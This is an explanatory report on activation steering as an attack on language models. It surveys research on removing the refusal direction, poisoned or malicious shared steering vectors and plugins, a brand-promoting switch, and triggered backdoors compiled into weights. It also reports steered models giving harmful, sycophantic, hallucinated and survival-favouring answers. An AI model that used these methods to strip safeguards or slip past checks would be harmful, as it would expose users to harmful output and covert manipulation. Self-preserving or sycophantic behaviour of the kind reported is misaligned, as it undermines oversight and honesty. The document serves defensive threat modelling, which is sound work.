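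The steering was meant to give better control of topic and tone. On OPT, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, it reduced an automated toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent. An attacker can use the same arithmetic equally well by choosing different texts or reversing the sign.

A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, and those differences end up in the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of the unrelated differences cancelled out.

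One study tested a refusal vector on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 50 new questions. The model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Adding a system prompt that encouraged refusal while the vector was subtracted raised the probability from 0.56 to 0.82, so text can still counteract steering.

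A model's choice between two letters is much easier to influence than a full written answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes this refusal vector as effective on multiple-choice questions but not on longer answers. The paper's own direction did change full written answers.

### Why layer and strength matter

A vector has little effect if the software adds it at the wrong layer. Panickssery and colleagues found that hidden states began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly from one layer to the next. Before that point, the hidden states show no clear difference for the vector to capture. Near the end, few layers remain to turn the change into a different answer.

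Researchers usually find a good layer by trial. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for example, describes testing a refusal vector at every layer of three models. Small changes in which layers are steered can greatly affect the result. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) got coherent harmful answers to 34% of requests when they steered four neighbouring layers of one model, but to only 0.3% when they steered just the last two of those layers.

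Strength matters because the later layers learned to process hidden states within a certain range. In the two-number example, a strength of 30 would change (1, 1) to (−29, 1), which is far from anything those layers handled in training. A real model pushed this far may repeat symbols or produce almost no text.

Cao and colleagues tested five steering strengths on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with 313 harmful requests. The weakest produced one coherent harmful answer. The middle strength produced them for 37% of requests, and the next one up for 13%. The strongest produced none, but only because the model was barely producing usable text (4 of the 313 answers were coherent). A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the steering was too weak, or so strong that it broke the model.

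An attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid steering strengths that garble the text, so a company can't rely on garbled answers to reveal an attack.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues compared hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones at many layers and token positions, and kept the most effective of the resulting vectors. Adding this vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

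To stop refusals, they removed the direction instead of adding its opposite. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the software replaces each hidden state h with

h − (r · h) r,

where r · h measures how far the state points along the refusal direction. In the two-number example, r is (1, 0), so (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) and the model answers.

Removal and addition behave differently when a request triggers a strong refusal. Suppose a request produces the state (4, 1). Adding three times (−1, 0) gives (1, 1), which the model still refuses, while removing the direction sets the first number to zero, giving (0, 1). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of plain addition, which applies the same change however much of the behaviour is already present. Removal can also fail, because zero may not be neutral. If the model refused whenever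 the first number was above −1, it would still refuse at (0, 1).

Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. To compare this method with other jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues made a mathematically equivalent change to the weights and tested it on a different set of 159 requests. Attack success rates on three Qwen models were 78% to 84%, compared with 7% to 10% for the unmodified models.

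The results for Llama 2 depended heavily on its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. With the prompt, the attack succeeded on 23% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Without it, the rates were 80% and 63%. The higher rates apply to an attacker who controls the whole system, because they can delete the prompt. An insider who can only switch on a vector may have to attack with the prompt in place. Such a prompt is worth having, but it isn't a dependable defence, since the Qwen models were about as easy to attack with their system prompt as without it.

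Ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal the change. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores for the largest model in each of five families changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

The same direction also helps explain one kind of text attack. Arditi and colleagues took a string of optimised adversarial text that jailbroke the smallest Qwen model and measured how far the model's hidden states pointed towards refusal. With the string attached, harmful requests scored much like harmless ones. A random string of equal length had no such effect. The adversarial text indirectly suppressed the same signal that steering removes. The experiment covered only one string and one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

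#### How far one direction goes

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as proof that such a direction exists, and warned that their findings might not generalise to larger or proprietary models. They also said the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated than one direction, although one direction is often enough to do serious damage.

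*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently, though attacks became less effective as the search for further directions continued. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model's hidden states could still mark a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. A defender who monitors the harmfulness signal might therefore still recognise the request.

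*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, impossible tasks and questions with missing information. The directions for these were clearly different, with a few pairs almost at right angles, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information.

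Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for a different kind of refusal. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals broadly. This selectivity limits the single-direction claim more than the attack, because an attacker who wants prohibited content has no reason to care whether the model still asks for missing information.

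The clearest counterexample is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports what happened when each of three candidate directions was removed and the model was given requests it normally refused. Removing the first led to coherent answers in 4% of cases, and removing the second had no effect. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

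GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than some of the models that Arditi and colleagues had broken, so size alone doesn't explain its resistance. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) greatly reduced refusals in a 320-billion-parameter model by removing a single direction from its weights. Some refusals of violent, sexual and hateful content survived every edit they tried. A company therefore needs to test its own model on several kinds of harmful request.

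### The Trojan Activation Attack

The usual citation for steering as an attack is *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023), presented at the CIKM conference in 2024. Wang and Shu cite an earlier blog post on the subject by Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery.

Wang and Shu assume an attacker who has an open-weight model but can't afford to fine-tune it. The attacker adds a harmful vector, then offers the compromised model to other people through a website, an API or a model hub. Their term "Trojan" is slightly misleading because the vector affects every request, without needing a secret trigger phrase.

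They made the vector by comparing a safety-trained model with a less restricted "teacher" model. They chose the layer where the two models' hidden states differed most, then looked for a steering strength that changed the behaviour without making the text unreadable. They targeted truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. The table gives their results for ordinary open-ended prompts.

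| Measure | Llama 2, before and after | Vicuna, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are true and informative | 65% → 55% | 29% → 25% |
| Toxic responses to toxic prompts | 3% → 83% | 35% → 94% |
| Average sentiment towards groups of people (−1 to 1) | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 76% → 48% | 82% → 2% |

The attack worked best on toxicity, but it was less reliable than the table suggests because the results changed with the prompt format. When Wang and Shu used prompts with two answer options, toxic responses from Vicuna rose only from 13% to 21%. With steering, Vicuna still refused 54% of harmful requests in that format, compared with 2% in the open-ended one.

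Wang and Shu's figures for refusals need particular care because they identified refusals by searching for set phrases. This method would miss an unusually worded refusal, and it could count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer began with a disclaimer, which they say often happened. Their unsteered Llama 2 model appeared to comply with 24% of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues, who used a classifier to judge the answers, measured 0% for the same model. Although the two studies used different requests, a gap this large suggests that the phrase method missed many refusals.

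Average sentiment is also a poor measure of bias, because a model that became equally negative about every group would score lower without favouring any of them. Results for individual groups are more informative. The vector made Llama 2 more negative overall, and it also widened the gap between the highest and lowest average sentiment among five religions from 0.21 to 0.41.

Wang and Shu also compared their steering attack with optimised adversarial text. On Vicuna, the two were about equally effective. On Llama 2, adversarial text reduced refusals to 16%, while steering reduced them only to 48%, so access to hidden states doesn't always give an attacker the most effective method.

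Some answers that counted as successes were also of little practical use. For example, when asked for code to send spam emails, the steered model gave an answer that Wang and Shu judged to be poor. An attack success rate based on the absence of refusal phrases does not measure whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

The paper is also an unreliable guide to how long the attack takes. The text gives about an hour and a half for computing a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the table gives 4:25, apparently in minutes and seconds.

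### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could produce the same effect.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' hidden states as a steering vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the original model and tested it on harmful requests unrelated to code.

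The table shows how often each model gave a coherent harmful answer to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
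| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, and again on a second test with 300 requests. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama were no more harmful than the originals, yet the vectors made from them were effective. Multiplying the difference probably amplified a change too small to show up in the fine-tuned models' answers. Testing only the fine-tuned models would have understated the risk of the vectors.

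The steered answers also stayed closer to the question, whereas fine-tuned models sometimes inserted unnecessary code into answers about subjects other than code. On a scale from 0 to 100 for this behaviour, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B scored 40 and the steered version scored 11, so the steered model's harmful answers were probably easier to use.

As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector in the same way from secure code. With this vector, the model gave no coherent harmful answers on either test, and almost all of its outputs were readable. The result with insecure code therefore wasn't just an effect of adding any vector to the hidden states. Vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice increased harmful answers.

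The experiments don't fully support the term "emergent misalignment". In the original research, the term referred mainly to harmful views and advice in response to open-ended questions, and a model could show it while still refusing direct requests for harm. Both tests in the steering study consist of direct harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusal could score just as highly. The results clearly show that a vector derived from insecure code can jailbreak a model, but they are weaker evidence that it gives the model generally harmful tendencies.

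Cao and colleagues do cite evidence closer to the original meaning. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors for writing vulnerable code could also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Korznikov and colleagues used other vectors and found little spread from one subject to another. The amount of spread seems to depend heavily on how someone makes the vector.

The exact rates are also uncertain. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B is 23% in the main results but 34% in the comparison of layers, although the set-up appears to be the same. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with 313 requests. The StrongREJECT test also used a low threshold, counting any score above zero as harmful. The second test counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, and steering still produced them for 15% to 62% of requests.

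An attacker using this method must first fine-tune a model, which removes the saving in effort that makes steering attractive to someone without the resources to train.

### Sycophancy, false answers and deception

An attacker might also want a model that flatters or misleads users but still refuses harmful requests. The evidence that steering can do this is weaker. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In one example, when a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model praised the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

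The multiple-choice results were weaker. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter model gave sycophantic answers an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vector reduced this to 0.56, but adding it, which was meant to increase sycophancy, also reduced it slightly, to 0.60.

Other vectors could strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Adding one for hallucination raised the probability of invented answers from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding another raised the probability of answers that favoured the model's own survival from 0.35 to 0.63. These figures come from choices between two written options, so they don't show that an agent with access to tools would act to keep itself running.

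To demonstrate deception, researchers would need to show that the model gave a false answer while its hidden states contained the correct one. The drop in truthfulness that Wang and Shu measured could instead come from confusion or lost knowledge. It still threatens the integrity of a service, since a wrong answer misleads the customer either way, but a threat model should describe it as lower accuracy unless tests show deception.

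### Switching experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to change behaviour while the model runs. In each expert layer, a small component called a router chooses a few experts for every token. The layer's output is

Σ g_e(x) f_e(x),

where f_e(x) is the result from expert e, g_e(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers the chosen experts. Someone who controls the running model can override the router, for example by setting one expert's weight to zero. This differs from the batching attack by Hayes and colleagues, in which an ordinary user fills up the experts' limited capacity.

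Switching experts doesn't require a steering vector, so a search for unauthorised vector files would not detect it. The company would have to check the routing code or record which experts the model uses.

Current evidence doesn't clearly show that refusal depends on a few identifiable experts. If refusal did depend on them, the attack would work well. Shi and colleagues describe RASET, a 2026 method that identified experts important for safety, but it changed their behaviour by training them, without changing the routing. They also report the main finding of *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which combined expert routing with steering directions. The refusal signal did not match the pattern of expert use, which suggests that attention plays a substantial part in refusal.

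Shi and colleagues' own results support this. In their 320-billion-parameter model, editing the experts alone removed less than a fifth as much refusal as editing them together with other parts of the network. This doesn't rule out expert switching as an attack, because editing an expert is not the same as turning it off. For now, expert switching belongs in the threat model of a company that runs a mixture-of-experts model, with a note that the evidence for it is weaker than for steering vectors.

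### What has been tested only on small models

The largest model tested varies a lot from one behaviour to another.

| Effect | Largest model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Less refusal, by editing one direction out of the weights | 320 billion parameters | Shi and colleagues |
| Less refusal, by removing one direction while the model runs | 72 billion | Arditi and colleagues |
| Less truthful answers | 70 billion | Wang and Shu |
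| Harmful answers from an insecure-code vector | 32 billion | Cao and colleagues |
| Changes in sycophancy, hallucination and survival answers | 13 billion | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Differences between 11 kinds of refusal | 9 billion | Joad and colleagues |
| More toxic and biased output | 7 billion | Wang and Shu |

These models are all open-weight, so the results don't establish whether the same methods would work on the leading closed models. The developers of the closed models could run the tests themselves.

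The example service's model has 8 billion parameters, and Arditi et al. and Cao et al. both weakened refusals in Llama models of that size. Unless its own tests show otherwise, the company should assume that an engineer who can change its serving software could weaken its model's refusals too.

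## Malicious steering vectors supplied by others

An outsider without access to the company's server can also weaken a model's refusals if someone at the company installs the outsider's file. The poisoned bold-formatting vector at the example service is invented, but researchers built and tested very similar attacks in 2026.

### How people share steering files

People share steering vectors much as they share models, on public hubs and mostly for free. Debian's manual for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open-weight models, lists options for loading a vector from a file, setting its strength and choosing the layers it affects, and a user can load several vectors at once. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point to ready-made vectors on the Hugging Face hub for Llama 3, Mistral Large and several other models, and to two free Python libraries, repeng and steering-vectors, for making and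 applying new ones.

Some of these vectors are for writing fiction. On Hugging Face, the user jukofyork publishes vectors that make a model's stories more descriptive, heavier on dialogue or gloomier, and includes the texts used to make them on the same page. Someone else adapted jukofyork's software to make similar vectors for Gemma 3. Hugging Face lists 308 downloads of *gemma 3 control vectors* in one month. The listed file contains about 177,000 numbers, enough for separate vectors at 43 layers if each vector has 4,096 numbers.

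A steering vector is specific to one model, so it is useful to share the texts it was computed from as well. Anyone can run the same texts through a different model to compute a new vector for it. Users can also check the original vector against the texts to see where it came from.

But each contributor is another person to trust. A company that installed the Gemma 3 vectors would be trusting the person who uploaded them, the person who wrote the original software and whoever wrote the texts. The company's customers would be trusting these people too, probably without knowing that the company used a vector.

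### What the libraries check

The software that loads a vector does little to protect the user. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*. None verifies a digital signature or compares the vector file with a known hash (a short code that changes if anybody alters the file). All let a vector read and write hidden states at any layer, and none limits the vector's size or monitors its effect on the model's text.

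The libraries differ in what else a malicious file could do.

| Library | File format | Can run code on loading | Can access other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
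| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No | No |

Pickle is a Python format that stores objects with instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can include commands. Opening a stranger's pickle file can therefore run the stranger's code. That code might copy customers' conversations or the company's passwords, so the attacker does not need to steer the model. The file's supplier has then gained much of an operator's access. GGUF and JSON files, by contrast, are meant to hold only data, such as numbers and labels.

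The audit isn't entirely consistent about which libraries have this problem. Yan and colleagues say the four libraries that can run code when opening a file all use pickle, but their table lists EasySteer with GGUF and JSON. They also report that rotalabs-steer doesn't have the problem, although it uses PyTorch files, a format traditionally based on pickle. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such code by default, so whether a library is vulnerable may depend on the installed version, and the audit doesn't give version numbers. A company should check how its own library opens files before relying on the table.

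Some of the other findings are less alarming than they sound. A steering library has to write to hidden states, so being able to do so at any layer is not a flaw in itself. The missing hash checks matter if someone alters the file after its publisher uploads it, but neither hash checks nor digital signatures help when the publisher is the attacker.

### Poisoning the texts behind a vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested what happens when the publisher is malicious and the user is careful. Their imagined attacker uploads a bundle that contains the contrasting texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector came from those texts. Before installing it, the user makes three checks:

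- recomputing the vector from the texts to confirm that the numbers match;
- reading the texts to see whether they look natural;
- trying the vector on harmless requests to see whether it does what the publisher advertised.

The attack aims to pass all of the user's checks. Recomputing the vector doesn't expose the attack, because the malicious change is in the texts from which the publisher computed it. The user's trial doesn't expose it either, because the trial includes no harmful requests.

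To poison the texts, the researchers replaced a few words with others that the model represents similarly, most of them near-synonyms, such as "concise" for "short". They didn't change the instruction that asks for the advertised behaviour, such as an answer in Spanish. Each replacement slightly changes the text's hidden state, and an automated search selected replacements that moved the resulting vector away from refusal. It made about 120 replacements across 40 texts, changing roughly 6% of the eligible tokens.

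Most of the edited texts still read naturally, although a few replacements were odd enough for a reader to notice. When the researchers asked a Claude model to look for harmful or tampered texts, it flagged only 17 out of 960.

#### Why small changes are enough

A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so many small changes can add up if they all push in the same direction. In the two-number example from the previous section, the first number in a hidden state represents refusal, the second represents formatting, and the model refuses whenever the first is positive.

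Suppose a clean vector for bold text is (0, 1), and a harmful request produces the state (1, 1). At strength 3, the steered state is

(1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 4).

The formatting number rises, but the model still refuses.

The attacker now changes a few words in each text. On average, the changes lower the refusal number by 0.25 in the texts that ask for bold and raise it by 0.25 in the texts that don't. The difference between the averages falls by 0.5. If the formatting difference also shrinks slightly, the poisoned vector might be (−0.5, 0.87). It has almost exactly the same length as the clean one but has turned 30 degrees away from refusal. The same harmful request then gives

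(1, 1) + 3 × (−0.5, 0.87) ≈ (−0.5, 3.6).

The refusal number is now negative, so the model answers, and it still uses bold.

For a harmless request with the state (−0.5, 0.5), the clean vector gives (−0.5, 3.5) and the poisoned one gives about (−2, 3.1). The model answers in bold both times, so the user's trial looks normal. For a request that triggers a very strong refusal, with the state (4, 1), the poisoned vector moves the state only to (2.5, 3.6), and the model still refuses. This kind of attack can therefore succeed on some harmful requests and fail on others.

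The example also shows why a company that loads several vectors has to test them together. A vector with a refusal number of −0.25 would move the harmful request's refusal number from 1 to 0.25, which isn't enough to stop the refusal. Two such vectors would move it to −0.5.

#### What the experiments found

The researchers tested vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text on two open-weight models, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Across the eight combinations of vector and model, the poisoned vectors led to harmful answers on 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than clean vectors at the same strength.

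Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. They had instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so garbled output should not have inflated the results.

The lowercase vector on Llama produced the largest increase, with the rate rising from 4% to 55%. The 55% is an average over three runs of the attack, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The combination most like the example service is the bold vector on Llama, which has the same number of parameters as the company's model. That vector raised the rate from about 5% to 49%. If the same rates applied to the company's 50 daily harmful requests, the number with harmful answers would rise from two or three to about 25.

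Poisoning the vectors barely weakened the advertised behaviour. Across the eight combinations, the share of harmless requests that produced it changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the two largest changes were increases. On Gemma, for example, the poisoned Spanish vector produced Spanish more often than the clean one did.

The lowercase vector on Gemma is an exception that doesn't support the claim of a hidden attack, because it was already bad before poisoning made it worse. Even the clean version produced lowercase text on only 14% of harmless requests, so a careful user would probably have rejected it. The clean version also led to harmful answers on 25% of harmful requests, compared with less than 11% for the clean versions of the other seven vectors.

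Measurements of the poisoned vectors support the explanation that they work by pointing partly in the direction that suppresses refusal. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle. The clean vectors had cosines between -0.10 and 0.10 with the refusal-suppressing direction, and the poisoned vectors had cosines between 0.22 and 0.59. The poisoned vector in the two-number example has a cosine of 0.5. When the researchers removed the refusal component from the poisoned vectors, the increase in harmful answers shrank by an average of 82%.

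Checking a vector's length would usually not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned vector's length was close to normal in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, the bold vector on Llama, the poisoned vector was 78% longer than the clean one, but mainly because the clean one was unusually short.

#### How far the results apply

The attacker in these experiments chose the recommended strength from a few values, taking the one that produced the most harmful answers while the vector still seemed to work properly. A company that chose its own strength might see a smaller effect. In the main experiments, the software steered the model only while it processed the request. In two further tests, the software also steered it as it wrote each token, at lower strengths, and the poisoned vectors still led to harmful answers on 43% and 40% of requests, compared with 2% and 6% for clean ones.

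An attack took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU, so cost would deter few people. But the attacker needs the target model's weights, which limits the attack to open-weight models.

It is less clear what would happen if a user ran texts poisoned for one model through another, because the researchers didn't test this. Transfer between models matters because people share the texts partly so that others can reuse them. The researchers also didn't test any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

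### Cruder tampering

A contributor to a shared collection of texts might tamper with it without searching for the most effective wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced or mislabelled whole pairs of texts and measured the effect on steering. They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including seeking power and resisting correction.

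Steering mostly tolerated the corruption until it affected 10% to 20% of the pairs. The arithmetic of averages explains much of this. Suppose somebody swaps the labels on a share p of the pairs, so that texts with the behaviour count as texts without it. On average, the vector v becomes

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v.

With 20% of the pairs swapped, the vector points in the same direction but has 60% of its original length. This weakens the steering, but a user can compensate by increasing the strength.

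Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour is more dangerous. If the other behaviour has the vector u, the result is

(1 − p)v + pu,

which turns towards u as p grows. For example, Anderson and colleagues took a collection meant to make models coordinate with other AI systems and mixed in pairs about resisting correction. The intended behaviour weakened and the models became more inclined to resist correction. When the two behaviours already had similar vectors, the effect on the intended one was less consistent and sometimes even positive, but the corruption still strengthened the unwanted one. The main results come from multiple-choice questions, so they say less about how the steered models would behave in conversation.

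The tolerance to 10% or 20% corruption is little reassurance against a deliberate attacker, because Anderson and colleagues corrupted a share of the pairs without searching for the most damaging texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues changed an average of about three words per text and chose each change for its effect on refusal. A collection can therefore contain no obviously bad pairs and still produce a malicious vector.

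### A safety plugin that promotes a brand

Attackers may have goals other than weakening refusals, and some of these are probably more profitable. Along with their audit, Yan and colleagues built a plugin that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, as advertised, but also makes it promote a chosen brand when someone asks about products.

The plugin contains two vectors and a small switch. At each step, the switch examines the model's hidden state and decides which vector to add. With the switch setting written as g, the hidden state h becomes

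h + α[g × v_brand + (1 − g) × v_refusal],

where α is the strength. When the switch detects a shopping question, g is 1 and the model gets the brand vector. Otherwise g is 0 and it gets the refusal vector. The researchers trained the brand vector to make the model mention the brand, describe it favourably and avoid its competitors.

When the library loads the plugin, the plugin installs the switch, which is a small piece of software. A file containing only a fixed list of numbers can't install a switch, so the audit's finding about libraries that run code matters here.

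The plugin was tested on five open-weight models with six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes. The attack success rate is the share of answers to neutral shopping questions that mention the brand. Models already mention famous brands fairly often, so the rates mean little unless compared with those for the same model without the plugin. The table gives the average across the six brands.

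| Model | Answers that mention the brand, without → with the plugin | Harmful requests refused, without → with the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31% → 81% | 74% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% → 94% | 84% → 98% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 31% → 81% | 16% → 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% → 75% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 36% → 77% | 92% → 96% |

For Coca-Cola on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate rose from 26.7% to 97.8%. Yan and colleagues give 97.8% as their highest result, but their table shows 100% for Nike on the same model. The increase for Nike was smaller, because the model already mentioned Nike in 48.9% of its answers without the plugin. The biggest increase was for Mercedes, from 8.9% to 95.6%.

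They also measured how many of the mentions were positive, since a mention isn't necessarily a recommendation. For Coca-Cola on that model, the share rose from 41.7% to 95.5%. The percentages imply that there were 45 questions, so the number of answers with a positive mention of Coca-Cola would have risen from 5 to 42. Each answer changes the rate by about two points, which is far too little to explain an increase of this size.

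#### How a company might notice

Sending harmful requests would expose the poisoned formatting vector but make this plugin look excellent, because the Mistral model went from refusing 16% of harmful requests to refusing all of them. To notice the problem, the company would have to ask the model about products and compare its answers with and without the plugin.

Harmless requests might also expose the plugin. The formula adds the refusal vector to every request that isn't about shopping, including a request to improve a cover letter. Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests. Yan and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for harmless requests, so their results don't establish that the plugin would seem normal in everyday use.

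An attacker could use a simpler method that doesn't need the switch. In a comparison that appears to use Coca-Cola and the smallest Llama model, an ordinary vector made from contrasting texts raised brand mentions from 37.8% to 88.9%. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 64%, which a safety test might detect. The switch therefore does more to hide the attack than to make the model promote the brand. A library that accepts only numbers would block the switch but still accept the simpler vector.

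Customers of the example service might ask the assistant to draft an article comparing two phones. A vendor can hide text on a web page telling the assistant to praise its phone, but that text can influence the article only if the assistant fetches the page. With the plugin installed, the assistant could favour the vendor in every comparison, and the company's logs would contain no planted text.

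#### Steering hidden in the weights

Refusing all third-party vectors and plugins would not fully prevent this kind of attack, because steering can also be built into a model's weights. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, making the steering take effect only when a trigger appears in the request. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, harmful requests succeeded 53.5% of the time with the trigger and 2.3% without it. Unlike an attack that uses a separate vector file, this one changes the weight file, so comparing that file with the original developer's copy would reveal the change.

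### No known real case

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported the use of a malicious steering vector against a real service. Aidakhmetov et al. and Yan et al. ran their attacks on their own copies of models, and neither group describes a case involving a real service.

Attackers may have had little reason to try. Aidakhmetov and colleagues acknowledge that people share far fewer vectors than models, and say they published early so that software maintainers could add checks before sharing vectors becomes more common. A few hundred downloads a month is a small audience, and many of those users probably run the model only for themselves. Someone who wants a model without refusals can modify a downloaded copy without deceiving anyone.

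An attack could also have gone unnoticed. People noticed the unauthorised change to Grok within hours because Grok raised the same political topic in unrelated conversations. Only people who make harmful requests see the effect of a poisoned formatting vector, and they have little reason to complain when the model answers. A favourable mention of Coca-Cola doesn't look unusual to a customer, because models often mention it anyway.

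If a company keeps no record of the vectors it loads, it may be unable to investigate even after somebody complains. The engineer who installed the bold-formatting vector at the example service should at least have kept a copy of the file and noted its source, its strength and the date. The company could then rerun an old request with and without the vector, even if the publisher had since deleted it from the hub.

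## Well-meant steering that weakens safety training

An engineer at the example service could compute the bold-formatting vector from the company's own texts instead of downloading it from the public hub, so no outsider would have touched the file. Steering with that vector could still make the model refuse less often, because the directions for different behaviours overlap in hidden states.

### How a harmless vector weakens refusals

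In the two-number example, the model refuses whenever the first number is positive. Suppose the engineer's texts that ask for bold also happen to be slightly more casual, and the model is readier to answer casual requests. The vector might then be (−0.2, 1) instead of (0, 1). At strength 3, a harmful request with the state (1, 1) becomes

(1, 1) + 3 × (−0.2, 1) = (0.4, 4),

and the model still refuses. Now suppose a user rewords the request as a jailbreak, which lowers its state to (0.5, 1). Without the vector, the model refuses this version too. With the vector, the state becomes (−0.1, 4) and the model answers. Neither the vector nor the jailbreak would have worked alone.

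Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, put this in general terms. If refusal depends on a score w · h, where h is the hidden state and w is the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then adding a vector v at strength α changes the score to

w · h + α(w · v).

The safety margin is the distance between a harmful request's score and the point where the model would answer. A steering vector can reduce this margin without causing any failure the operator would see.

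Better-matched texts reduce accidental overlap, but probably can't remove all of it. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably represents far more concepts than that.

### Behaviours that overlap with refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding one of two simple, fixed jailbreak templates raised it to 80%. One template told the model not to apologise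 or refuse, and the other made it begin with a set sentence.

The 42% is an extreme case. Without a jailbreak, steering changed that model's rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points, up or down, across all behaviours and strengths. For the other five models, the average change was between 1.5 and 4.2 points. The 80% also includes attacks that would have succeeded with the jailbreak alone. The largest increase from steering that Li and colleagues report is 57 points, so the jailbreak alone must have worked at least 23% of the time.

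Jailbreaks greatly increased the effect of steering in some models. With the set opening sentence, the average change was 20.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 2.8 for Llama.

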